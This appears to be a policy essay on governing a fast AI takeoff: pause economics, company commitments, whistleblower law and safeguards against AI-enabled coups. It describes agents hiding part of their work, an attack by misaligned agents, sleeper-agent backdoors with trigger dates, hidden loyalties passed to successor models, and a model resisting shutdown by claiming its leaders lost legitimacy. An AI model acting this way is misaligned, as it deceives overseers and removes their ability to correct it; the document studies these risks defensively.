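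The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is about two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, it votes 6–4 to continue with some quick fixes, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it votes 8–2 to restrict Agent-4 and investigate, and humans keep control, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

AI 2027 uses the votes to produce two different stories, so they are not evidence of how real directors would behave. The timing is more useful, because the committee does not exist until after the leak, and its members have to learn what Agent-4 is, decide whom to believe and weigh the rival's position all at once. At 50 times the old pace, even a rule requiring a meeting within 72 hours would allow five months' worth of progress before the vote, so what the company does by default during those hours would matter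 more than the meeting.

In the story, the White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but gives up after employees protest, much as OpenAI's board had to in 2023.

A real board could rehearse the scenario in an afternoon. The directors would get the safety team's inconclusive memo, the company's actual progress multiple and the names of the people on call that day. They would have to vote before leaving the room, then phone the engineer who would carry out the order.

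## Deciding to slow down or stop when rivals are close

A committee that votes to restrict a research model also has to decide what the company does next. Suppose the progress multiple has passed its trigger, the logs show agents hiding part of their work, and the nearest rival is three months behind. The company has at least seven options, and it can combine most of them.

| Option | What it costs | Can the company undo it? |
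|---|---|---|
| Continue with more safeguards | Little time, but the danger remains | It can change its mind, but may not be able to repair the harm |
| Move chips from capability research to safety research | Some speed | Yes, within a day or so |
| Slow down, for example by waiting between generations | Part of the lead | It can speed up again, but can't get the time back |
| Stop training and using the research model | Possibly the whole lead | The same, and staff who left may not return |
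| Tell rivals | Shows them how far the company has got | No |
| Tell a government | Some control over what happens next | No |
| Go public | Investors' confidence, and thieves learn what the model can do | No |

A company can freeze a model and restart it a few days later if the alarm was false, but it can't take back a warning to officials and rivals. If the evidence is weak, it therefore makes sense for the company to change its research before warning them. The delay should be short, though, because they also need time to react.

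Moving chips to safety research slows progress less than one might expect. If a company raises safety's share of its research chips from 5% to 50%, safety research gets ten times as many chips and capability research keeps about 53% of its own (50/95). In the growth model, progress then continues at 53% of its old pace if λ is 1 and at 73% if λ is 0.5. The main problem is deciding which AI does the extra safety work. Using the model under suspicion would give it more influence over its own safeguards, so an older and weaker model would be a better choice.

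Telling rivals also carries a legal risk, because competition law restricts agreements between competitors. A warning about a specific failure is probably legal, but an agreement to slow down may not be. Telling a government may also backfire, because reporting that a model is dangerous also reveals that it is powerful, and officials worried about China might want the company to go faster.

### Spending a lead

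A company that is three months ahead can pause for three months before its rival draws level, if the rival stays at the old pace. More generally:

time until the rival draws level = L / (m − s)

If a rival is moving faster than the leader, the lead lasts L/(m − s) months, where L is the lead in months of development at the pre-takeoff pace, m is the rival's progress multiple, and s is the leader's own, which is zero during a full stop. A leader that is three months ahead can stop for six and a half weeks if the rival's multiple is 2, or about nine days if it is 10. Slowing down makes the lead last longer than stopping does. If the rival is at the pre-takeoff pace, a leader going at half that pace stays ahead for six months, compared with three if it stops.

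The rival may also speed up during the pause. If its speed multiple starts at 1 and doubles every month, the rival closes a three-month gap in about seven weeks.

All of this assumes that the rival has to do the work itself. If it can steal the model, it can close most of the gap in a day. The table below assumes that a theft wipes out the whole lead. For a leader that stops completely with a three-month lead, it shows the average time before the rival catches up or steals the model.

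| Rival's pace | No theft | 10% chance of theft a month | 50% chance of theft a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 13 weeks | 11 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| 2 times the old pace | 6.5 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 10 times the old pace | 9 days | 9 days | 8 days |

Good security doubles the usable lead against a slow rival but adds only a day against a very fast one, which would catch up before it had time to steal much. However, the thief may not be the nearest rival. A state two years behind could catch up the day after it copied the model, if it had enough chips to run it. It could then use the model to do its AI research, so its progress would also speed up.

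A pause may make the model weights more attractive to thieves, since a stolen copy would match the company's best model for longer. The company therefore has to do its security work before the pause, while it still has a lead to protect.

Companies can also easily overestimate their lead by comparing their own internal model with a rival's latest public one, which leaves out whatever the rival is using internally. If that comparison shows a three-month lead, but the rival releases its models six weeks after it starts using them internally, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the actual lead would be about six weeks.

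Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the time gained by slowing down is valuable only if the company has a use for it. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to scheme or cheat in any interesting way. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models show many of the failures that researchers need to study, and he believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

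No company has a lead of a year or two, so gaining that much time would require several companies to slow down together. A company acting alone might get six weeks. If it gave safety research ten times the usual number of chips, it could do up to 60 weeks' worth of that research in those six weeks, or about 19 weeks' worth if λ is 0.5 for safety research too. That would be enough to fix a known fault, but probably not to develop a new theory of how to align such systems.

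### What companies have promised

In its first scaling policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures could not keep up. By October 2024, the policy had a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, since Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to say so publicly and press the American government to act.

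The February 2026 rewrite dropped the general promise to pause but still promised a delay if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. This condition makes some sense, because only a company that is ahead can slow down without falling behind. But Anthropic could avoid the duty by concluding that a rival was level with it, a conclusion that outsiders could not easily check.

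OpenAI's framework includes a halt at its "Critical" level, but it also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully add to the overall danger. Its safeguards must also stay stricter than the other company's.

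Either clause is easy to defend on its own, but if several companies have one, each can use the others to justify relaxing its rules. The least careful company sets a low level of caution, the next relaxes its rules to just above that level, and a third can then cite both. Each company would be right that it had added only a little risk.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes.

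Verifying that rivals have slowed down or stopped is the difficult part, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips and electricity they use have many other purposes. Anyone who kept training in secret could take the lead. Countries have solved similar problems, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but such systems took decades to build. Anthropic's promise depends on a verification system that nobody has built, so for now it commits the company to very little.

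In his September 12 essay, Amodei went further and called for slower progress now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

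The essay proposes three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Then companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace. Third, governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean leaving enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it, without halting training.

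The heads of rival companies quickly agreed, at least in public. As Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times story *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all wrote on social media that they supported a slower pace. Their posts did not commit their companies to anything.

By November, Amodei was proposing legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This seems to conflict with the company's earlier statement that it would expect to pause if others did. Perhaps Amodei means only that an agreement to pause is unrealistic at present. A board that wanted to halt research for six weeks after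 a bad test result would get little help from either text, because such a result would not prove that safe AI is impossible.

### Conitzer's game

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models the choice as a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. Each player either starts recursive self-improvement or holds off. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1 but also causes expected damage of r, which both players suffer equally.

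If the risks are additive, two starts do twice the damage of one. If both players start, each gets 1 − 2r. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0.

Conitzer also looks at the opposite extreme, in which a second start adds no risk. This would be true if self-improvement either always ended in disaster or never did, and nobody knew which. Both players then get 1 − r if both start. The payoffs give these results:

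| Damage (r) | The risks add up | A second start adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Prisoner's Dilemma: both start, and both lose | Both start, and both gain a little |
| 3/2 | Neither starts, whatever the other does | Stag Hunt: both start or neither does, depending on what each expects |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. A promise to hold off is worth little because the player who breaks it gains. The AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1 and the risks add up, though people usually describe it as one.

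The Stag Hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. In this version, a player who expects the other to hold off will also hold off, since starting alone brings a loss of 1/2. But a player who expects the other to start might as well start too, because the danger exists either way.

Conitzer compares rival AI developers to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one lights them every evening, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. Conitzer thinks people could end up in this situation out of habit, because small candles used to be safe and everyone still expects candles even though shops now sell only very large ones.

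The payoffs also determine how much a company has to trust its rival. If a second company starting self-improvement adds no risk, holding off is better when the chance that the rival also holds off is above 1/r. That threshold is two-thirds when r is 3/2 and 10% when r is 10. So the more dangerous a company thinks self-improvement is, the less proof it should demand that its rival will stop before it stops itself. This is awkward for companies whose leaders talk about extinction but won't pause without full verification.

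Public promises are more useful in a Stag Hunt, since nobody gains by breaking them. The September posts by Altman, Musk and Hassabis might have had some effect if all three believe that r is above 1. But if even one company is optimistic enough to put r at 1/2, it will start whatever the others do. If a second start adds no risk, a company that puts r at 3/2 should then start too, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had started.

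Conitzer admits that the truth is probably somewhere between the two extremes, and that there may be no single button to press. Companies could create one by defining a clear red line. This would also make it easier to discuss when to restart, though perhaps not easy to decide. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement would be acceptable. Its spreadsheet ranged from fixing computer security to ensuring that AI did not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining quite different outcomes. A company that stops without written conditions for restarting could spend the whole pause having the same disagreement.

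### Whether one company should stop alone

Several critics think Anthropic should stop without first settling what its rivals will do. In November, shortly before Anthropic's share sale, Steven Pinker, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and several Nobel laureates signed a statement against the company's pursuit of self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes two of the institute's founders, who also signed. Anthony Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop immediately and push for laws that would make its competitors do the same. Max Tegmark accuses Anthropic's executives of warning the public about extinction while telling investors that self-improvement is their competitive advantage.

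Anthropic says a company can pause alone right away, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause. A solo pause would change who leads without starting the wider discussion the world needs. If a slowdown lets the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could be less safe.

Whether this is right depends on how much more careful the leader really is. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the leader gets there first and 20% if its careless rival does, and a pause would cut the leader's figure to 5%. If q is the chance that the rival overtakes during the pause, the risk with a pause is:

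5% × (1 − q) + 20% × q

If the leader pauses, the risk is below 10% as long as q, the rival's chance of overtaking, is less than one in three. So even a leader that is twice as safe as its rival should pause if it has a secure lead and doesn't use all of it. If the rival's risk is also 10%, pausing reduces the risk unless the rival is certain to overtake. Most AI companies seem to believe they are more careful than the others, but at least some of them must be wrong.

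The example assumes that only the first company to get there matters, and that the pause doesn't change how the rival behaves. Both assumptions could be wrong. A rival that sees the leader stop might take the danger more seriously, or it might put more chips into research because it now has a chance of winning.

Amodei believes in a version of the first effect, called the "Race to the Top". A company adopts a safety practice, attracts recruits with it, and asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In this account the method works best for the leader, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once and drawing others into both. Amodei concedes that a company can also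 set an example from second place.

That seems a fair objection to staying ahead whatever the consequences, but it leaves open what the company should do with a lead it already has. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. If so, the company already accepts that it can give up some of its lead, and the disagreement is about how bad the evidence must be before it gives up more.

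Competition with China is often the last argument raised against stopping. Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also thinks there are other ways to restrain China, and that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If a company paused for a few weeks, the rivals most likely to take the lead would be other American companies. The argument about China is stronger when the pause would last a year or two, or when the company has poor security.

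### The calls for limits in September 2026

A company would find it easier to stop on its own if others were under pressure to stop too. Governments and campaigners tried to create some of that pressure in the two weeks after Amodei's essay.

On September 21, leaders and ministers from countries including Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It lists 22 names, and neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

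The leaders did not ask anyone to slow down, and testing before deployment may miss internal use. Three days later, civil society organisations addressed both problems in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement until companies can do it safely. It points out that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and asks for a common threshold that independent experts verify. An authority with enforcement powers would make developers show that their most capable systems are safe, including those they use only internally.

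In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, asks governments to invest in hardware that can verify how others use their chips, so that America and China could one day trust an agreement. In Conitzer's Stag Hunt, this would make each side more confident that the other was holding off. Brakel also warns governments not to shield the companies from liability in return for their cooperation.

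The American government instead favored pressing ahead. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, complained of hearing from President Trump that only beating China matters. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

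A company with a bad test result today therefore can't count on a government to stop its rivals, but it might be able to arrange a verifiable pause with one of them. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable. One organisation could place evaluators inside both companies and tell each whether the other had really stopped its largest training runs, without revealing anything else. The companies' lawyers would have to approve this under competition law, which could easily take longer than a six-week pause, so they should start before anyone needs it.

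## What employees can refuse, report and prevent

If two companies agree to pause, each needs to know whether the other has stopped. An outside evaluator might take days to find out, but the engineers who run the training jobs would know the same afternoon. The engineers could also refuse to restart those jobs. A frontier AI company still needs hundreds of experts to design experiments, repair failed training runs and keep the chips in use, and it can't force them to do this work well.

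Technology workers have used this power before. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2023 OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and got Sam Altman back as chief executive. They were opposing their own board, which shows that employees do not always push for caution.

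### How a fast takeoff weakens staff

Automation will probably take this power away late and rather suddenly. Suppose AI does 90% of a company's research and people do the other 10%. If nothing can go ahead without that 10%, a walkout stops the research completely, as it would if people did everything. But once AI can do the last essential step, even badly, a walkout only makes the research slower or worse. METR's October findings suggest that Anthropic had not reached that point, so its researchers could still delay its best models. If employees wait until the danger is clearer, the company may no longer need them.

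Secrecy also matters, because nobody can object to a project they don't know about. Suppose each person who knows about a dangerous project has a 1% chance each month of telling someone outside the company.

| People who know | Chance that somebody speaks within one month | Within three months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |
| 500 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The real chance for the group of five is probably lower, because leaders would choose people they trusted. They could be this selective because AI would be doing the work, whereas an ordinary research programme needs too many people.

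Employees also have money at stake. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that could exceed $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). An employee with $3 million in shares who sees a one in four chance of losing them by speaking up faces an expected loss of $750,000. But a listing may make some employees bolder once they are free to sell, because someone who has sold enough shares to live on can afford to quit.

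### From an objection to a public warning

An employee with a concern would normally start by telling a manager. This takes minutes and is enough for most honest mistakes. If the manager made the decision or ignores the objection, the employee can use a protected internal channel. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for reports of catastrophic risks. The company must update the employee every month and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every three months, according to Tech Policy Press. An employee who waited for two monthly updates before doing anything else would use up most of a three-month takeoff.

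Refusing to do a task works best when the company needs that particular person. If one engineer has to approve a research model's access to shared code, a refusal delays the access until somebody overrules it, which leaves a record. A refusal has much less effect when it comes from an engineer who supervises a few dozen agents among thousands, since a colleague can take over the same day. Refusing as a group is stronger, but American labour law mainly protects employees who act together over their own working conditions, and it is unclear whether that protection covers refusing to train a model that might endanger the public.

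Telling a regulator can help if the regulator has legal powers that fit the problem. Resigning frees the employee to speak but ends their access to information, and the people who resign over safety are usually those most likely to notice the next problem. Going public is the fastest way to reach rivals, investors and governments at once, but it has the least legal protection. It can also give thieves useful information, so an employee should leave out technical details that the public doesn't need.

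This order makes sense when there is plenty of time. In a takeoff lasting a few months, an employee with strong evidence may need to tell a director and a regulator on the same day.

### Exit agreements and the letter of 2024

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign in 2024 with nearly $2 million at stake. He kept his shares because OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements, not because any law protected him.

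In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The letter asked AI companies to do four things:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk
- create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
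- support a culture of open criticism
- promise not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

SB 53 later required large developers to create an anonymous channel, though only inside the company. The last request is the most demanding, because a company would have to let employees judge when its procedures had failed. It is also the most useful in a short takeoff, when a procedure can fail just by being slow.

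### Letters, resignations and firings since then

In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that the nonprofit should keep control. The next month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked the restructuring, probably influenced this decision more than the former employees did.

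In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing down AI development if that became necessary. The letter was hardly a protest against management, since Fortune (2026) listed Dario Amodei among the signatories and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It shows that many employees want a slowdown if everyone slows down, but nobody knows how many would refuse to work if their own company carried on.

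An earlier letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", tested this a little more. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that staff urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on how AI may be used. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place, so the signatories were asking their own companies to give up something those companies wanted.

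Resignations over safety have become fairly common. In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported several within a week at OpenAI and Anthropic. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew the most attention. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. By Coxon's account, OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

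Two people still working at Anthropic then publicly backed parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Senior staff at Anthropic, at least, could say such things openly without first resigning.

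Amodei published the essay calling for slower progress within a week of Coxon's resignation. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI also pledged to slow down and paused training of its most capable models. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The Hugging Face attack had already frightened many people and Amodei gave other reasons, so Coxon doesn't deserve all the credit for the companies' promises. Still, one resignation helped set off a national argument within days, which few regulators could have done.

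The firing of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni at OpenAI reduced openness. OpenAI said that the three employees had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for that investigation and wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." Korbak said that OpenAI gave its reason only verbally, citing the way Korbak had communicated with METR.

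The other two cases also depend on what the rules were. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and says that managers knew about this work and that the materials shared had sensitive details removed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove that access, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. Korbak and colleagues say in their letter that Wang reported this to the executive within minutes.

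Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish, and the three fired employees have an obvious reason to defend themselves. But the letter says that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. If so, nobody could have been sure what they were allowed to tell METR. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which seems sensible whether or not the firings were fair.

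Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute from January 2026. OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Almost nobody outside the company could prove retaliation in a case like this, and other employees will notice that.

### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. They fit AI poorly because a company can do something extremely dangerous without breaking any law. An employee's legal protection therefore depends a lot on where they work and what their job is.

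| Law | Who it protects | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic |
| California, general labour law | All employees | No |
| New York, general labour law | Employees and contractors | Yes, including serious danger to a single person |
| Proposed federal law | AI employees, and contractors in one version | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific" |
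| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and others linked to them | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules |

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* credits the California law with covering some dangers that break no law. But the danger must meet the law's threshold for a catastrophe, and an employee can rarely show in advance that a flaw in a research model would kill more than 50 people. The law does not explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even when the danger is imminent.

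It is also unclear who counts as responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The phrase might cover anyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. Contractors are not protected, although companies often use them to test models. A California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the amendments to the bill. Evaluation organisations such as METR are not protected either.

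If the company retaliates, the fine is at most $10,000, which is 0.002% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation, and the company then has to show that it would have acted the same way anyway. A lawsuit is the more serious deterrent, though it mostly helps employees after they have lost their jobs.

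A report might achieve little even if the employee who makes it is well protected. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Suppose an employee learns that the progress multiple has reached 10 and managers have not told the board. Fast progress is legal, so the employee would have to argue that it creates a specific danger of losing control of a model.

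A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework also breaks SB 53, and any employee, whatever their job, is protected when reporting that to the government. More precise public promises therefore let staff safely report more. For example, if the framework says that managers must tell the board within 24 hours when the multiple passes a trigger, employees can report a failure to do so.

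SB 53 also bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting these dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague, according to the text on FindLaw. An agreement like OpenAI's old one therefore could not stop a safety researcher from reporting to the state, though it might still prevent them from talking to a newspaper.

US federal law protects federal government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, but it usually protects private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the broader standard to people who work in AI. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Sayidali and colleagues think the amendment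 gave these protections their best chance of a vote. Both proposals would also bar companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law from 2002, also protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer is misleading its shareholders. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so from then on its employees could use the law if they thought the company had lied to investors about its safety measures. The law does not cover a report of a danger unless the company has also misled investors about it.

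In Europe, the 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It goes further than California's law by covering whistleblowers' relatives, which matters because couples often both work in AI, and by protecting people who go public if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. But it covers breaches of EU rules, which may not apply to a model that runs only in California. It would probably do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco, where the first warning is most likely to come from.

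### When the leaders are the danger

So far the employee has had somebody above the problem to tell. That fails if the people at the top are the problem. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize control of a country. Anyone who has tried this in the past needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and coups often fail because some of them refuse. AI that can do those jobs removes the need to ask them. They describe three ways this could happen:

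1. **AI loyal to individuals.** A leader replaces staff with AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law or the institution. At an AI company, the chief executive would no longer need willing researchers. In a government, a president might no longer need willing soldiers.
2. **Hidden loyalties.** Somebody trains a model to serve them secretly while it behaves normally for everyone else. If that model then helps to train its successors, it can pass the loyalty on. Armies and ministries that later adopt the models would be relying on systems that answer to someone else.
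3. **Exclusive access.** A small group has AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons, persuasion or planning. It could run many thousands of copies on its project while everyone who might stop it still relies on much weaker systems.

A software-only takeoff makes the third of these most likely, because the best systems would exist in one company and few people would know how good they were. It also makes the second easier, because models would train other models faster than people could check them.

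There is good reason to doubt that a coup would take place during the takeoff. AI companies, unlike governments, have no armies, and a takeoff on fixed chips produces no robots or missiles, so nobody could conquer a country in a few months with the software alone. But somebody could plant a hidden loyalty in the models during the takeoff and use it years later, when the same models run factories, banks and weapons.

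A second objection is that the leaders of AI companies do not seem to want to seize power. That may be true, but a company can get new leaders, and a government could take over a largely automated company more easily than one that depends on its staff. A leader who thinks a rival is about to seize power might also do so first and regard it as self-defence.

The danger of human leaders using AI to seize power overlaps with the danger of misaligned AI, even though some people think the second is bigger and that worrying about the first distracts from it. Somebody using AI to seize power has to trust it with a great deal, and can't have many humans check it without giving the plan away. If the AI has goals of its own, that gives it a very good opportunity to pursue them.

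SB 53 is weakest when a company's own leaders misuse a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack or murder that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, but LawAI notes that it leaves out the same crime when a human directs the model to commit it. An employee could still report the crime under California's general whistleblower law, but secretly training a model to be loyal to the chief executive might not be a crime. SB 53 sensibly doesn't require the company to send internal reports to the officer or director they accuse, though this may not help much at a company where one person can replace the whole board.

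### Safeguards against a few insiders

Most of the proposed safeguards try to put back the need for other people's cooperation, which automation removes.

Shared authorisation requires more than one person to approve certain actions, such as retraining the main research model, removing its refusals, or assigning it a large share of the chips. If each signatory would independently refuse an improper order half the time, requiring three signatures instead of one raises the chance that the order fails from 50% to 87.5%. But if the chief executive picks all three signatories and can fire them, their decisions are hardly independent. At least one should be someone the chief executive can't appoint or dismiss, such as a person who works for the board. Collecting signatures causes some delay, so the list of actions that need them has to be short.

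Access logs record who used the strongest models and for what. They should cover executives too, and people outside the executives' control should be able to read them. The logs contain the company's most valuable secrets, so leaders will object to sharing them. A reasonable compromise is to let auditors see who used the model, how much computing they used and the general purpose, and to require a second approval before anyone opens the full text.

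The company can also train models to refuse to help anyone, including its own leaders, seize power illegally. These refusals would provide some of the check that reluctant soldiers and officials provide today. The training is useless if the leaders can run a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests. Banning such versions would be a mistake because they have legitimate uses in safety testing, but the company can require more than one person to authorise each use and can delete the copies afterwards.

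It seems better for a model to decline a task and report it to named people than to sabotage the work or contact the police. A model that decides for itself when its company's leaders have lost their legitimacy might also resist a proper order to shut down, and a scheming model could claim lost legitimacy as an excuse to do the same. Reporting can also fail at scale if too many reports are false. If agents take six million actions a day, one false report per million actions would produce six a day, which a small team could handle. One per 10,000 would produce 600 a day, and people would soon stop reading them.

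Hidden loyalties need a different approach, because the model seems to behave well. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A loyalty to one person could have a similarly narrow trigger, and a tester who didn't know the trigger would probably never set it off.

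Auditors have had some success at finding hidden goals. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the only one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. Real cases could be harder, because the objective was not a loyalty to a person and the people who planted it did not try very hard to defeat the auditors. The result is still a good reason to give auditors the training data, since a loyalty must have a source and the record of what went into a model may be easier to check than its behaviour.

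Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want companies to share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has sole access to them. This conflicts with security, since each added group is another target for thieves and could misuse the capabilities itself. Giving the groups supervised access, without handing over the weights, would reduce these risks. A company could start with its auditors and the government's AI testers, who need access for other reasons.

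### What to agree before the window opens

All of these, and the rules for staff, are easier to agree on now, while nobody knows who will be in charge at the critical moment or which side of a dispute they will be on. During a takeoff, an employee who sees something alarming will be tired, busy and unsure whether anyone else is worried. If colleagues have agreed beforehand that a particular event is serious, the employee only has to decide whether it has happened.

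A company could write a short list with its staff, for example:

| Event | Tell first | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody turns off a research model's monitoring without a recorded approval | Head of evaluation, at once | A named outside director within 24 hours |
| A large project is missing from the safety team's list | Internal auditors, the same day | A named outside director within 48 hours |
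| A trigger fires and the board's committee does not meet | The committee's chair, after 72 hours | The attorney general |
| A manager asks staff to hide a test result from directors or auditors | A named outside director, the same day | The attorney general |
| An executive asks for a model that secretly answers to one person | Two outside directors, the same day | The attorney general and a federal authority within 48 hours |

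The events on the list should be observable, because people could argue for weeks about whether "the model seems dangerous." If the company puts the list in its published safety framework, ignoring it would violate SB 53, and every employee would be legally protected in reporting the violation. The company should also promise in writing not to punish anyone for reporting a listed event, even if the danger is legal or the employee is wrong. It can extend this promise to contractors, whom California's law does not cover.

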